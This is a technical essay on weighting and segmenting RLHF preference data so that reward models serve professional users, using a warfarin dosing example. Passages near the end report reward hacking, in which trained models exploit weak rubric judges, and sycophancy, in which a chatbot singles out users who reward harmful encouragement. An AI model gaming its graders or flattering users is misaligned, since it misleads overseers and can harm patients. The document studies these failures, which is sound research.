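Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 comparisons, 1,000 from high-stakes professional use and 9,000 from everything else. The weight for each group is

weight = target share / observed share

The table shows how the weights depend on what the target counts. The figures are invented.

| What the target counts | Assumption | Target for professional use | Weight on professional records | Weight on the rest |
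|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10% of messages are professional | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| People | 20% of users are professionals | 20% | 2 | 0.89 |
| Economic value | 30% of revenue comes from professional use | 30% | 3 | 0.78 |
| Harm from error | A professional error does 9 times as much harm | 50% | 5 | 0.56 |
| Harm from error | A professional error does 100 times as much harm | 92% | 9.2 | 0.09 |

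No dataset can show which target is right, because each favours different people. Weighting by messages favours the heaviest users, while weighting by people can give a very different mix, as in the figures for health questions on ChatGPT. Weighting by spending favours whoever pays. Weighting by harm favours people whose questions carry the most risk, who need not be professionals. A pharmacist might catch a wrong dose that a parent would give to a toddler, so a target based on harm could put more weight on the parent's question than on the pharmacist's.

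### Sampling and weighting

The simplest method is stratified sampling, in which the developer sets a quota for each group and draws records to fill it. A cap is a quota that only sets a maximum, like Meta's rule that no character could supply more than 3% of conversations. To reach a 50% target by sampling alone, the developer could keep all 1,000 professional comparisons and 1,000 of the others, and discard the remaining 8,000.

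Importance weights keep every record. The developer trains the reward model to minimise

(1/N) × sum of (weight × loss) over all N comparisons

With weights of 5 and 0.556, the two groups contribute equally to the total, and one professional vote counts as much as nine others.

Subjects with equal numbers of prompts can still have unequal influence on a reward model. Some reward models write out a judgment before giving a verdict, and *RM-OPD* (2026) points out that longer judgments give a subject a larger share of the training tokens. If prompts are split equally between medicine and film, and the medical judgments are three times as long, medicine gets 75% of the tokens. The paper corrects for this by dividing each subject's target share by its share of tokens.

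Weights make the most difference when a reward model can't fit both groups' preferences. The simple model from earlier can't, because it gives warmth the same value on every prompt. Between equally accurate answers, casual users pick the warmer one 70% of the time and professionals 50%. When professionals cast 10% of the votes, the warmer answer wins 68% of comparisons, and its reward is higher by ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. Reweighting professional votes to 50% of the total lowers that gap to 0.41, which is closer to the zero that suits professionals but further from the 0.85 that suits casual users.

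### The cost in noise

Uneven weights make the result depend heavily on a few records. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 1,000 × 25 + 9,000 × 0.309, or about 27,800. The effective sample size is therefore 3,600, which means the weighted data are about as noisy as that many equally weighted comparisons. Random errors are √(10,000/3,600), or 1.67, times as large as without weighting. If votes split about evenly, the standard error of a win rate rises from 0.5 to 0.83 percentage points. With the 92% target, the effective sample size falls to about 1,190.

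Weighting wastes less data than sampling down to 1,000 comparisons of each kind, which would leave only 2,000. But the 3,600 figure applies only to the average over the whole target mix. On professional questions alone, the developer still has 1,000 votes and a standard error of 1.6 points, whatever the weights.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put importance weights into a Bradley–Terry reward model for a different purpose. As a chatbot is trained, its answers become less like the ones raters compared, so the researchers gave more weight to comparisons of answers that the current chatbot would be likely to write. On a summarization task and a chat task, this produced better chatbots than standard training did. Their guaranteed limit on the reward model's error is proportional to the largest weight,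 so it is five times as high when the largest weight is 5 as when it is 1.

They also describe softening the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. In the example, taking square roots changes the weights from 5 and 0.556 to 2.24 and 0.745. Professional votes then make up 25% of the total weight instead of 50%, and the effective sample size rises to 8,000.

### Weighting groups of raters

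Pollsters use post-stratification to correct a sample that doesn't match the population. They estimate each group's opinion separately, then average the estimates according to the groups' shares in a census. Petrova and colleagues did this for their ranking of 28 chatbots:

adjusted score = baseline score + (1/√3) × sum of (census share × group's adjustment)

The sum covers every group by age, ethnicity and politics. A group's adjustment is how much more or less it likes a chatbot than the average rater does, and the factor 1/√3 keeps three sets of adjustments on the same scale as one. The researchers first recruited similar numbers of people from each of 22 groups and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group, so no group's estimate depended on just a few people.

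A developer could treat profession the same way. Suppose casual users score a friendly answer 0.3 higher than a cautious one, and nurses score it 0.6 lower. With 10% nurses, the friendly answer leads by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.21. With 50% nurses, it trails by 0.15. The developer has to know each rater's profession, but can change the target mix without retraining because the group estimates stay separate until the last step.

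### Training for the worst-served group

Worst-group methods avoid setting a target mix by hand. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train the policy to minimise

the largest of L₁, L₂, …, L_K

where L_g is the average loss on group g's comparisons. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the weight of the group it came from:

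weight ← weight × e^(η × loss × N/N_g)

It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Here η sets the speed of adjustment, and N/N_g compensates for groups with few comparisons. The update shifts weight towards groups that the policy fits badly.

In simulations with two groups of unequal size and different preferences, the method produced a lower error for the worst-served group than either ordinary training or weighting by group size. When the groups were the same size, weighting by size had no effect, but the method still helped. Ramesh and colleagues then used it to train a small Gemma model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and results improved for the worst-served country. They warn that the method can reduce average performance and offers little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

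However, high loss doesn't always mean poor service. If physicians split evenly on a question of values, the average loss on their votes can't fall below ln 2, or 0.69, while the loss for film fans who agree 90% of the time can fall to 0.33. The algorithm would keep adding weight to the physicians' votes even though no policy could fit them better. It could also put most of its weight on companionship users if they were the worst served.

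*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) lets the group shares move only a limited distance from those in the data, which makes the method less extreme. It also allows for changes in prompts and preferences within each group. Its upper bound on the training error shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons from that group. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) guards against shifts in the preference data as a whole, without dividing the data into groups.

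Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead train a reward model for each group and choose the policy that maximises

the smallest group's average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The algorithm assigns each user to whichever reward model best predicts that user's votes, retrains the reward models on their assigned users, and repeats. It doesn't require group labels, but it does require a record of which votes came from the same person.

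They first showed how badly one pooled reward model can serve a minority. They had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different preferences. With equal numbers from each group, the reward model predicted 70% of the minority's choices. When the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, it predicted 49%, and at ten to one it predicted 42%, which is worse than guessing.

The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by the minority's preferences, picked the trained chatbot's answers over those of the original model:

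| Test | One reward model, 10:1 mix | One reward model, equal mix | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of groups | 45% | 52% | 60% |
| Second pair | 46% | 54% | 56% |
| Third pair | 45% | 53% | 56% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, training left the minority with worse answers than before. Balancing the data, which reweighting tries to imitate, closed between about half and four-fifths of the gap to MaxMin. Each test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The MaxMin runs also started with equal numbers of users in each group, so they don't show that the algorithm could find a small group of professionals among many casual users.

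### Giving each view its share

Standard training turns a narrow majority into a total victory. If 51% of raters prefer answer A, a policy with no KL penalty always gives A. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose that the policy should instead give each answer roughly as often as raters rank it first. Their axiom of population-proportional alignment requires, for every answer y,

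P(policy gives y) / (share of raters who rank y first) ≥ α

where α is positive and equals 1 for perfect proportionality.

Comparisons limit how many raters can rank an answer first, even though they don't reveal first choices. If an answer wins 40% of votes against some rival, at most 40% of raters can rank it first. The proposed method takes each answer's lowest win rate against any rival, u, and gives that answer with probability u divided by the sum of all the u's.

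In the earlier dosing example, the full calculation beat both alternatives 60% of the time, and the short summary beat the leaflet advice 90% of the time. The lowest win rate against any alternative is therefore 60% for the calculation, 40% for the summary and 10% for the leaflet advice. The policy gives the answers in proportion to these rates, so they appear 55%, 36% and 9% of the time. The calculation's 55% share is close to the 60% of raters who rank it first, whereas the Bradley–Terry scores put the summary first.

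Kim and colleagues prove that no method that satisfies their axiom can always choose an answer that beats every other by majority vote. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, their method's choice beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF, while its α was 0.49, compared with zero for RLHF. A setting lets developers trade α against win rate. On a language model with simulated groups that differed in expertise, the differences from DPO were small, with α rising from 0.132 to 0.143 and the win rate falling from 77.0% to 76.1%.

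Proportionality makes sense for matters of taste, such as how formal an answer should be, but less sense for facts. If only 37% of raters pick the correct dose over a wrong one, a proportional chatbot gives the wrong dose 63% of the time. The method also represents whoever voted, so a developer that wants professionals to count for more still has to choose a target mix.

### When large networks ignore the weights

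Importance weights can have little effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights affected the results early in training, but after many passes through the data, most of the networks classified about the same share of test images as dogs, whatever the weights. The same happened when they trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases.

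Giving a training example a weight of 5 is like copying it five times. If a network already classifies every training example correctly, the extra copies don't move its decision boundary, because there are no errors to trade off. L2 regularization, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect of weighting. Removing examples from one class also changed the results, even where weighting did not.

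Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute this to the loss function. Logistic losses, which include the Bradley–Terry loss, shrink exponentially as the network grows more confident, so eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter. A loss that shrinks more slowly restored the weights' influence and raised test accuracy by up to 9% over the weighted standard loss. Based on their theory, they recommend cubing the usual weight ratio for simple linear models, which would turn the 9 in the example into 729. A developer who changed the loss would also lose the usual link between score gaps and win rates.

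*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the negative result to worst-group training. It proves that in very wide networks trained for long enough, changing the example weights during training leads to nearly the same model as using no weighting. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

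These results may not carry over fully to reward models. Developers commonly train reward models for only one or two passes through the data, when weights still have an effect, and contradictory votes on the same pair make a perfect fit impossible. Ackermann and colleagues' weights did improve their chatbots. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) tested weights in language-model fine-tuning and found that they improved or worsened the results depending on the method used to calculate them.

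Sampling is the safer choice if a developer suspects that its reward model has memorised the votes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites work in which discarding majority examples reduced errors on the minority in large networks, while upweighting the minority failed. It also cites Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset could make models much more robust than fine-tuning on a large unbalanced one.

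### Problems that weights cannot fix

Reweighting cannot add pharmacists' preferences to a dataset if no pharmacist has voted. If only three have, giving their votes a weight of 5 amplifies their personal habits as well as their expertise.

Reweighting doesn't correct raters' mistakes either. When the accurate answer to a dosing question wins 37% of lay raters' votes, it still wins 37% after the developer multiplies every vote by five, but the wrong ranking now has more influence on the rest of the reward model. A developer that upweights professional prompts without checking who rated them could therefore make the reward model worse.

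Reweighting also leaves the hidden context in place. In the earlier illustration, professionals picked the accurate answer 80% of the time and casual users 30%. With 90% casual votes, the accurate answer wins 35% of comparisons and trails by 0.62. Reweighting to an equal mix raises its share to 55% and puts it ahead by 0.20. The ranking now suits professionals, but the lead is far smaller than professionals' votes alone would produce, and most casual users would still prefer the other answer.

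If the records don't show who voted, a classifier could flag the ones that are likely professional, but even small error rates matter a lot when the group is small. Suppose it catches 90% of the 1,000 professional records and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,000. Half of the 1,800 flagged records are then wrong. If the flagged records are weighted to make up 50% of the total, real professional records make up only 26%, and each wrongly flagged record counts more than four times as much as a non-professional record that wasn't flagged.

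Careless votes can cause similar trouble. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the comparisons where a minority's vote contradicts a general reward model, because these show how the minority's preferences differ. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 votes by nurses, the general model matches their real preferences on 80% of pairs, and 5% of the votes are mistakes. The method would keep 190 genuine disagreements and 40 mistakes, raising the error rate from 5% to 17%.

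### Buying specialist judgments instead

Reweighting costs almost nothing, so the practical question is what to buy once it has done what it can. With a 50% target and equally noisy votes, the effective sample size for P professional and C other comparisons is

4 × P × C / (P + C)

With 1,000 professional comparisons and 9,000 casual votes, the effective sample size is 3,600, as before. Even unlimited casual votes could not raise it above 4,000. Adding about 2,460 professional comparisons would bring it back to 10,000. At Mercor's rates and 15 minutes each, they would cost roughly $31,000 to $62,000.

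Adding one professional comparison to the original dataset raises the effective sample size by 3.24, while adding one casual comparison raises it by 0.04. Professional comparisons are therefore the better purchase unless they cost more than 81 times as much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates $0.10 to $0.70 for each pair its trained annotators judged, and *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites $0.67 for a commercial annotation service. Specialists at $12.50 to $25 a judgment cost 19 to 37 times as much as the commercial service, which is well under the threshold, but 125 to 250 times as much as the lowest estimate of $0.10, which is over it.

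The threshold falls as the developer collects more specialist votes. The best ratio of casual to professional comparisons is the square root of the professional price divided by the casual price. If specialists cost 25 times as much, the developer should aim for five casual comparisons for each professional one.

This assumes that the developer cares about the average over both kinds of use. If it cares only about dosing questions, and training on votes about films doesn't help the reward model judge answers to them, casual votes aren't worth buying at any price. More data can also add little to general performance. The Skywork team found that 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement.

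Buying judgments also lets the developer choose pairs of answers that the existing data lack, which no set of weights can create.

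## Separate rewards for separate uses

A reward model whose only inputs are a prompt and an answer gives the same pair the same score no matter who asked, however the developer weights the data. *Segmentation* avoids this by dividing the data by task, user or setting. The developer then uses a separate reward model or separate criteria for each part, or adds an input to a shared model that identifies the part being scored.

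Suppose three people ask whether it is all right to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding.

| Who asks | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| A pharmacist checking a prescription | Explains the mechanism, lists what else raises this patient's risk, and suggests alternatives |
| A parent whose daughter takes warfarin and has just had ibuprofen | Says to give no more and call a doctor or pharmacist now, and describes the signs of bleeding |
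| Someone in a role play with a ship's doctor | Stays in character without presenting the combination as harmless |

These answers differ in vocabulary, length and urgency, but they agree about the danger.

### Telling the reward model the context

The most direct method is to add the context to the reward model's input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give medicine as an example, since the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a dataset in which every prompt has two answers and two contexts, and the better answer changes with the context. A model that doesn't see the context can only guess, so it is right about half the time. With the context, accuracy was much higher:

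| Model | Context is a one-sentence criterion | Context describes the situation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| A reward model with 7 billion parameters | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same reward model after training on contexts | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Without special training, the models did better when the context stated what a good answer should contain. For the warfarin question, "explains the mechanism and suggests alternatives" would probably help a reward model more than "the user is a pharmacist".

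Pitis and colleagues also derive a limit on how wrong the predicted gap between two answers' scores can be:

error ≤ (error when the model has the true context) + (difference between its predictions for the true and assumed contexts)

Suppose a technical answer should score 1.4 higher than a plain one for the pharmacist. The reward model predicts a difference of 1.2 if the context identifies the user as a pharmacist and −0.6 if it identifies the user as a parent. If the developer's system mistakes the pharmacist for a parent, the error can be at most 2.0, with 0.2 from the reward model's prediction for pharmacists and 1.8 from misidentifying the user. Now suppose one answer warns about bleeding and the other calls the combination safe. A good reward model would predict the same large difference for both users, so confusing them would add nothing to the error.

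The main failure is that reward models sometimes ignore the context. Pitis and colleagues told several models to rate poor answers higher. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a small Llama 3 model still agreed with the original voters 70% of the time, compared with 73% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo followed the instruction better, and its agreement fell from 72% to 39%. The contexts in the main dataset are also synthetic, so the results don't show how well a reward model would predict what real pharmacists prefer.

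### Several scores and a gate

A reward model can also score several qualities separately and then decide how much each one matters for the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a model called ArmoRM that rates an answer on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network called a gate reads the prompt and gives each objective a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1:

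score = sum of (gate's weight for the objective × answer's adjusted rating on it)

Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the adjustment subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one, chosen so that the adjusted rating has zero correlation with verbosity.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model it was built from. Its score was higher on reasoning (97.3 versus 86.4) but lower on ordinary chat (96.9 versus 99.4). ArmoRM was also trained on additional data, so the gate may not account for all of the overall improvement.

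If a prompt mentions the patient's clotting tests, the gate could put more weight on correctness and technical detail. But the weights depend only on the prompt, so the pharmacist and the parent get the same weights if they type the same sentence.

The gate can also give accuracy too little weight. Suppose a developer adds an objective for staying in character, and the gate learns to weight it 0.8 and accuracy 0.2 on role-play prompts. A reply that stays fully in character but calls the combination harmless scores 0.8. An accurate reply that only half stays in character scores 0.2 for accuracy plus 0.4 for character, or 0.6. Because the gate learns its weights from votes, role players who don't know about the interaction could train it to favor the inaccurate reply.

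### Inferring the type of user

When the records don't say who a rater is, a developer may be able to infer it from the rater's other votes. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that reads a few comparisons by one person and estimates a hidden variable, z, standing for that person's type. The reward model then scores answers using z:

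P(A preferred to B, given z) = sigmoid(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Training rewards the system for predicting the person's votes and penalises estimates of z that are far from a common starting distribution. Nobody has to label the types, but the developer must know which votes came from the same person. Poddar and colleagues report that their models outperformed existing methods by 10–25% at predicting the preferences of different users. The models can also pick the comparisons that would reveal most about a new user, so fewer questions are needed. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, likewise trains the chatbot itself to behave differently for different values of z.

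Rare types of user are hard to identify from their choices. Suppose pharmacists choose the more technical answer 80% of the time and everyone else does so 30% of the time. If one user in ten is a pharmacist, a user who picks the technical answer five times in a row has a 94% chance of being a pharmacist. If only one user in a hundred is a pharmacist, the chance falls to 58%.

Pitis and colleagues tried something similar with written profiles. They had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as five imaginary users would, and then infer each user's profile from a sample of those labels. Their reward model's average accuracy was 53% without a profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two comparisons, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. Inferring a profile this way requires comparisons from the user, and the parent with an urgent question may never have made any.

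Even a long history shows a user's taste more readily than their expertise. A parent who enjoys technical explanations could have the same z as a pharmacist, and so get an answer that describes platelet function but leaves out the advice to call someone.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

Siththaranjan and colleagues handle hidden context differently, using reward models that output a distribution of possible scores for each answer. One version estimates a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a set of score levels. This method requires no information about the user.

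Suppose the ship's doctor falsely replies that a sailor's stomach can take both drugs. Role players, who make up 80% of raters, value this reply at 2, and pharmacists, the other 20%, value it at −4, so its average is 0.8. An accurate reply that everyone values at 0.5 loses if the developer ranks replies by their averages, but wins if the developer ranks them by their tenth-percentile scores, which are −4 for the false reply and 0.5 for the accurate one. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this kind of risk aversion to jailbreaks, and it greatly reduced how often their reward model preferred the harmful answer.

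The method can flag the disagreement but can't give the pharmacist an answer suited to pharmacists. As *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) explains, the method averages over the hidden context separately for each answer, so it doesn't track which votes came from the same person. It would also miss an error that no rater noticed, because all the scores would be high. And it treats a dispute about jokes much like a dispute about bleeding, so a very cautious developer could end up with a chatbot that avoids anything some people dislike.

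### Criteria written by specialists

Specialists can also write a rubric, and an AI judge can then check each point. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, criteria about avoiding common mistakes 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. For the parent's question, an essential criterion could be that the answer tells her to contact a doctor or pharmacist. The pharmacist's rubric could require the mechanism, and the role player's could give credit for staying in character. The judge needs no information about the user beyond the rubric, but whoever writes or selects the rubric has to know which of the three is asking.

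Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on an AI judge's overall marks out of ten. In a further experiment, they compared different ways of producing the reward:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
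|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Specialists may therefore not need to write every criterion if they supply good answers for an AI model to work from.

However, adding up points can give partial credit to a dangerous answer. One rubric concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. An answer that recommended the full 780 could still earn 1.7 out of 5.3 points for the formula and the patient's data. The best-performing version of the method avoids fixed sums by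 showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score, but this makes the reward harder to predict.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that models learn to exploit both the judge and the rubric. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one. Every 25 training steps, three more capable models checked the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit. With the weak judge, the share of new medical credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

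Many of these errors involved criteria with two parts. If a criterion required the answer to warn of bleeding and tell the parent to call a doctor, the judge might accept the warning alone. Judges also gave credit for claims the answer only implied. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar fault called vacuous credit, where judges give high scores even though the required information is missing.

Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both to train their models and to score them on HealthBench, so their gains may partly reflect the judge's mistakes. Those mistakes are unlikely to explain all of the gains. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, HealthBench scores rose until step 200 under the weak judge, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450.

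A better judge didn't solve the second problem. The three checking models compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model trained this way might give the parent a long list of warnings that includes a false one. The size of the decline is uncertain because the checkers were AI models and the researchers ran each training setup only once.

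### Rubrics in medicine, law and finance

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds segments into its rubrics. The team took 7,034 medical prompts from public chat datasets. GPT-5.1 drafted criteria based on physicians' choices between two answers, and physicians then revised the drafts. From the results, the team distilled 119 reusable principles, sorted by urgency, how much information is missing, whether the user is a professional, and 21 types of task. One type is medication safety, including interactions, so the pharmacist and the parent would share some principles and differ on others.

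Training on these rubrics improved a small Qwen model's score on the hardest HealthBench questions:

| Rubrics used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2% |
| AI drafts | 21.2% |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9% |
| Rubrics generated from the principles | 24.4% |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2% |

The physicians' revisions added less than two points, but their votes had already guided the drafts. Training on medical criteria didn't make the model worse at other tasks. Its creative-writing score on a benchmark of general prompts rose from 13.2 to 61.3 in the last version. Its score on a test of medical reasoning rose much less, from 39.2 to 44.7, which suggests that the rubrics mainly taught the model how to present and qualify what it already knew.

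*Health-SCORE* (2026) also replaces question-specific criteria with reusable ones, and reports results competitive with human-written rubrics at much lower cost. In law, *LexReward* (2026) turns a list of legal quality standards into rubrics and preference data for training reward models. *LexRubric* (2026), by contrast, is a benchmark for testing models. Legal practitioners and researchers wrote its criteria, which cover matters such as emergency procedures and differences between jurisdictions.

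Financial work is at a similar stage. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a conference on AI in finance, proposes expert-guided rubrics as rewards for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) uses AI agents that follow an expert guide to write rubrics for financial research questions, and a reviewer from a different model family checks every item. The rubrics are for evaluation, and a developer that trained on one would need a separate rubric to test the result.

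### Preference data from specialists

A developer can also keep the usual comparisons and change who makes them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 people. Annotators for science and engineering questions needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the internet but not use language models. The prompts came from WildChat and ShareGPT, another collection of conversations users had shared. None of the dataset's four parts is devoted to medicine, law or finance. A general annotator or a biology graduate might therefore judge the warfarin question, and their vote would shape the answer for all three people who ask it.

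Annotators with clear instructions seem to focus on substance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, used a language model to sort the reasons annotators gave for their choices. Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned qualities associated with sycophancy. But a confident tone can sway people without their knowing it, so these figures may understate its influence.

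Specialists' votes didn't always produce the best reward model for their own subject. A model trained only on the software engineers' votes chose the better code 54.8% of the time on JudgeBench, compared with 66.7% for one trained on the science and engineering votes. The software engineers had instructions to consider comments and coding style, but JudgeBench tests only whether the code is correct. Pharmacists' votes could likewise produce a model that is worse at picking correct answers if a developer asked them to judge how clearly answers were written.

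Combining data from the specialist groups can also make a reward model less accurate. A conventional reward model trained on the general, science and code data scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, but adding the multilingual data lowered its score to 68.9%. A reward model that wrote a critique before scoring improved from 73.4% to 75.1% with the same addition. This suggests that more capable reward models can apply different standards to different prompts without a separate model for each, although they need far more computing power.

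NVIDIA's data cleaning could remove rare expertise. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected three to five votes on each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. If only one of four annotators knew about the warfarin interaction, this procedure could discard that annotator's vote.

In *ClinAlign*, three physicians judged each of 7,034 pairs of medical answers that already had labels from public datasets. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs, which means that two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Individual physicians agreed with the original labels 60% to 64% of the time. Lyu and colleagues attribute this gap of six to ten percentage points to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. The gap is small enough that the original labels contained much of the information that a second physician's vote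 would have. Some of those labels came from HelpSteer3's paid annotators, so this isn't purely a measure of casual users. The average also covers every kind of medical question, so it could hide much larger differences on questions where an error is hard to spot.

The physicians' work cost $15,173, or about $2 a question, much less than the prices quoted for specialists elsewhere. It took 632 hours, or about five and a half minutes a question, which is quick if that time includes three votes and at least one round of revision.

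### Separate products

Companies can tailor a product to different groups of users without changing how they train its model. They can put a tone setting, or a statement that a hospital's users are clinicians, in the system prompt. The prompt is also easier to change than the trained model. After the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the system prompt in one night, but it had to bring back an earlier model to undo the effects of training. A tone setting in the prompt can still affect accuracy, as Ibrahim and colleagues' warm system prompts did.

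A health product could apply the same criteria in training or at the time of use. *Health-SCORE*'s criteria can serve as training rewards or go straight into the prompt. *ClinAlign* includes a tool that classifies a question and writes a rubric for it, which the chatbot uses to revise its answer. This improved several models' scores on the hardest HealthBench questions without further training, but the gains levelled off after a few revisions.

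OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't train on business customers' conversations by default, which is the clearest published difference between their business and consumer versions. So a hospital can keep its pharmacists' questions out of training and still use a model that consumers' ratings helped to shape. Meta's social characters and Cursor's coding models are better examples of separate rewards, because each company trained them on feedback from the product they were built for. When OpenAI limited its use of user feedback after the sycophancy episode, it described the change as a general adjustment and gave no separate weights for professional use.

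Written behaviour rules can also work at either stage. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses a fixed set of principles to guide training on every kind of task. A rule that accuracy comes before pleasing the user would change the rewards if graders applied it when they compared answers. But general rules give a grader little help with specialist facts, and a grader that doesn't know that warfarin and ibuprofen interact can't judge whether an answer about them is accurate. Gunjal and colleagues found that scoring every answer against the same generic criteria, such as whether it contained correct information, worked less well than using a separate rubric for each question.

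### Mistaken and false identities

Any method that depends on knowing who the user is will sometimes misidentify users. *ClinAlign* uses GPT-5.1 to label users as professionals if they mention formal training or write like professionals. It could label a pharmacist typing quickly on her phone as a member of the public, or a parent who has read the leaflet closely as a professional.

Giving a parent the pharmacist's answer is the worse mistake, because she may not realise that she needs to call someone. A pharmacist who gets the parent's answer can ask for more detail. When in doubt, a developer can reward the answer that is safe for either of them, or reward the chatbot for asking whether anyone has already taken both drugs. The answer to that question matters more than the user's job, and *ClinAlign*'s principles already distinguish cases where a follow-up question could supply missing information.

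Users can also claim a role they don't have. In a role play, "I'm a pharmacist" may be part of the story. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters also have a reason to misstate their preferences, because doing so can pull the reward model towards what they want. A login from a hospital's account is better evidence of a role than a sentence in a chat, although it doesn't reveal what the person knows. If a claimed role changes only the level of detail, a false claim does little harm on the warfarin question. A false claim can do more harm on questions about lethal doses, where the detail itself is dangerous.

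Small segments also give noisy estimates. With 100 votes from pharmacists that split about evenly, the standard error of a win rate is 5 percentage points. A developer can reduce the noise by combining the segment's win rate with the overall one:

estimate = [n / (n + m)] × segment's win rate + [m / (n + m)] × overall win rate

Here n is the number of votes in the segment, and m sets how much weight the overall figure gets. Suppose an answer wins 70% of pharmacists' votes and 45% overall. With n = 100 and m = 50, the estimate is about 62%. As pharmacists cast more votes, the estimate moves towards their own figure. ArmoRM also shares information, in that all its objectives use the same underlying language model and only the final layers are new.

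### Accuracy for everyone

Personalised rewards could make sycophancy worse. The parent hopes to hear that her daughter will be fine. If she has often chosen reassuring answers, a reward model that infers her type will score reassurance higher for her. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out the few users who rewarded harmful encouragement, and personalisation gives a chatbot the information it needs to do this.

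One reply is to personalise only style and to make accuracy a floor that every answer must reach:

reward = segment's style score, if the answer passes the accuracy check
reward = a fixed low score, if it fails

In the role-play example, the false reply that scored 0.8 would now get the low score, however well it stayed in character. The best reply would be accurate and in the voice of the ship's doctor. A floor also covers people the system has put in the wrong segment, and the many serious questions that come up in casual chats.

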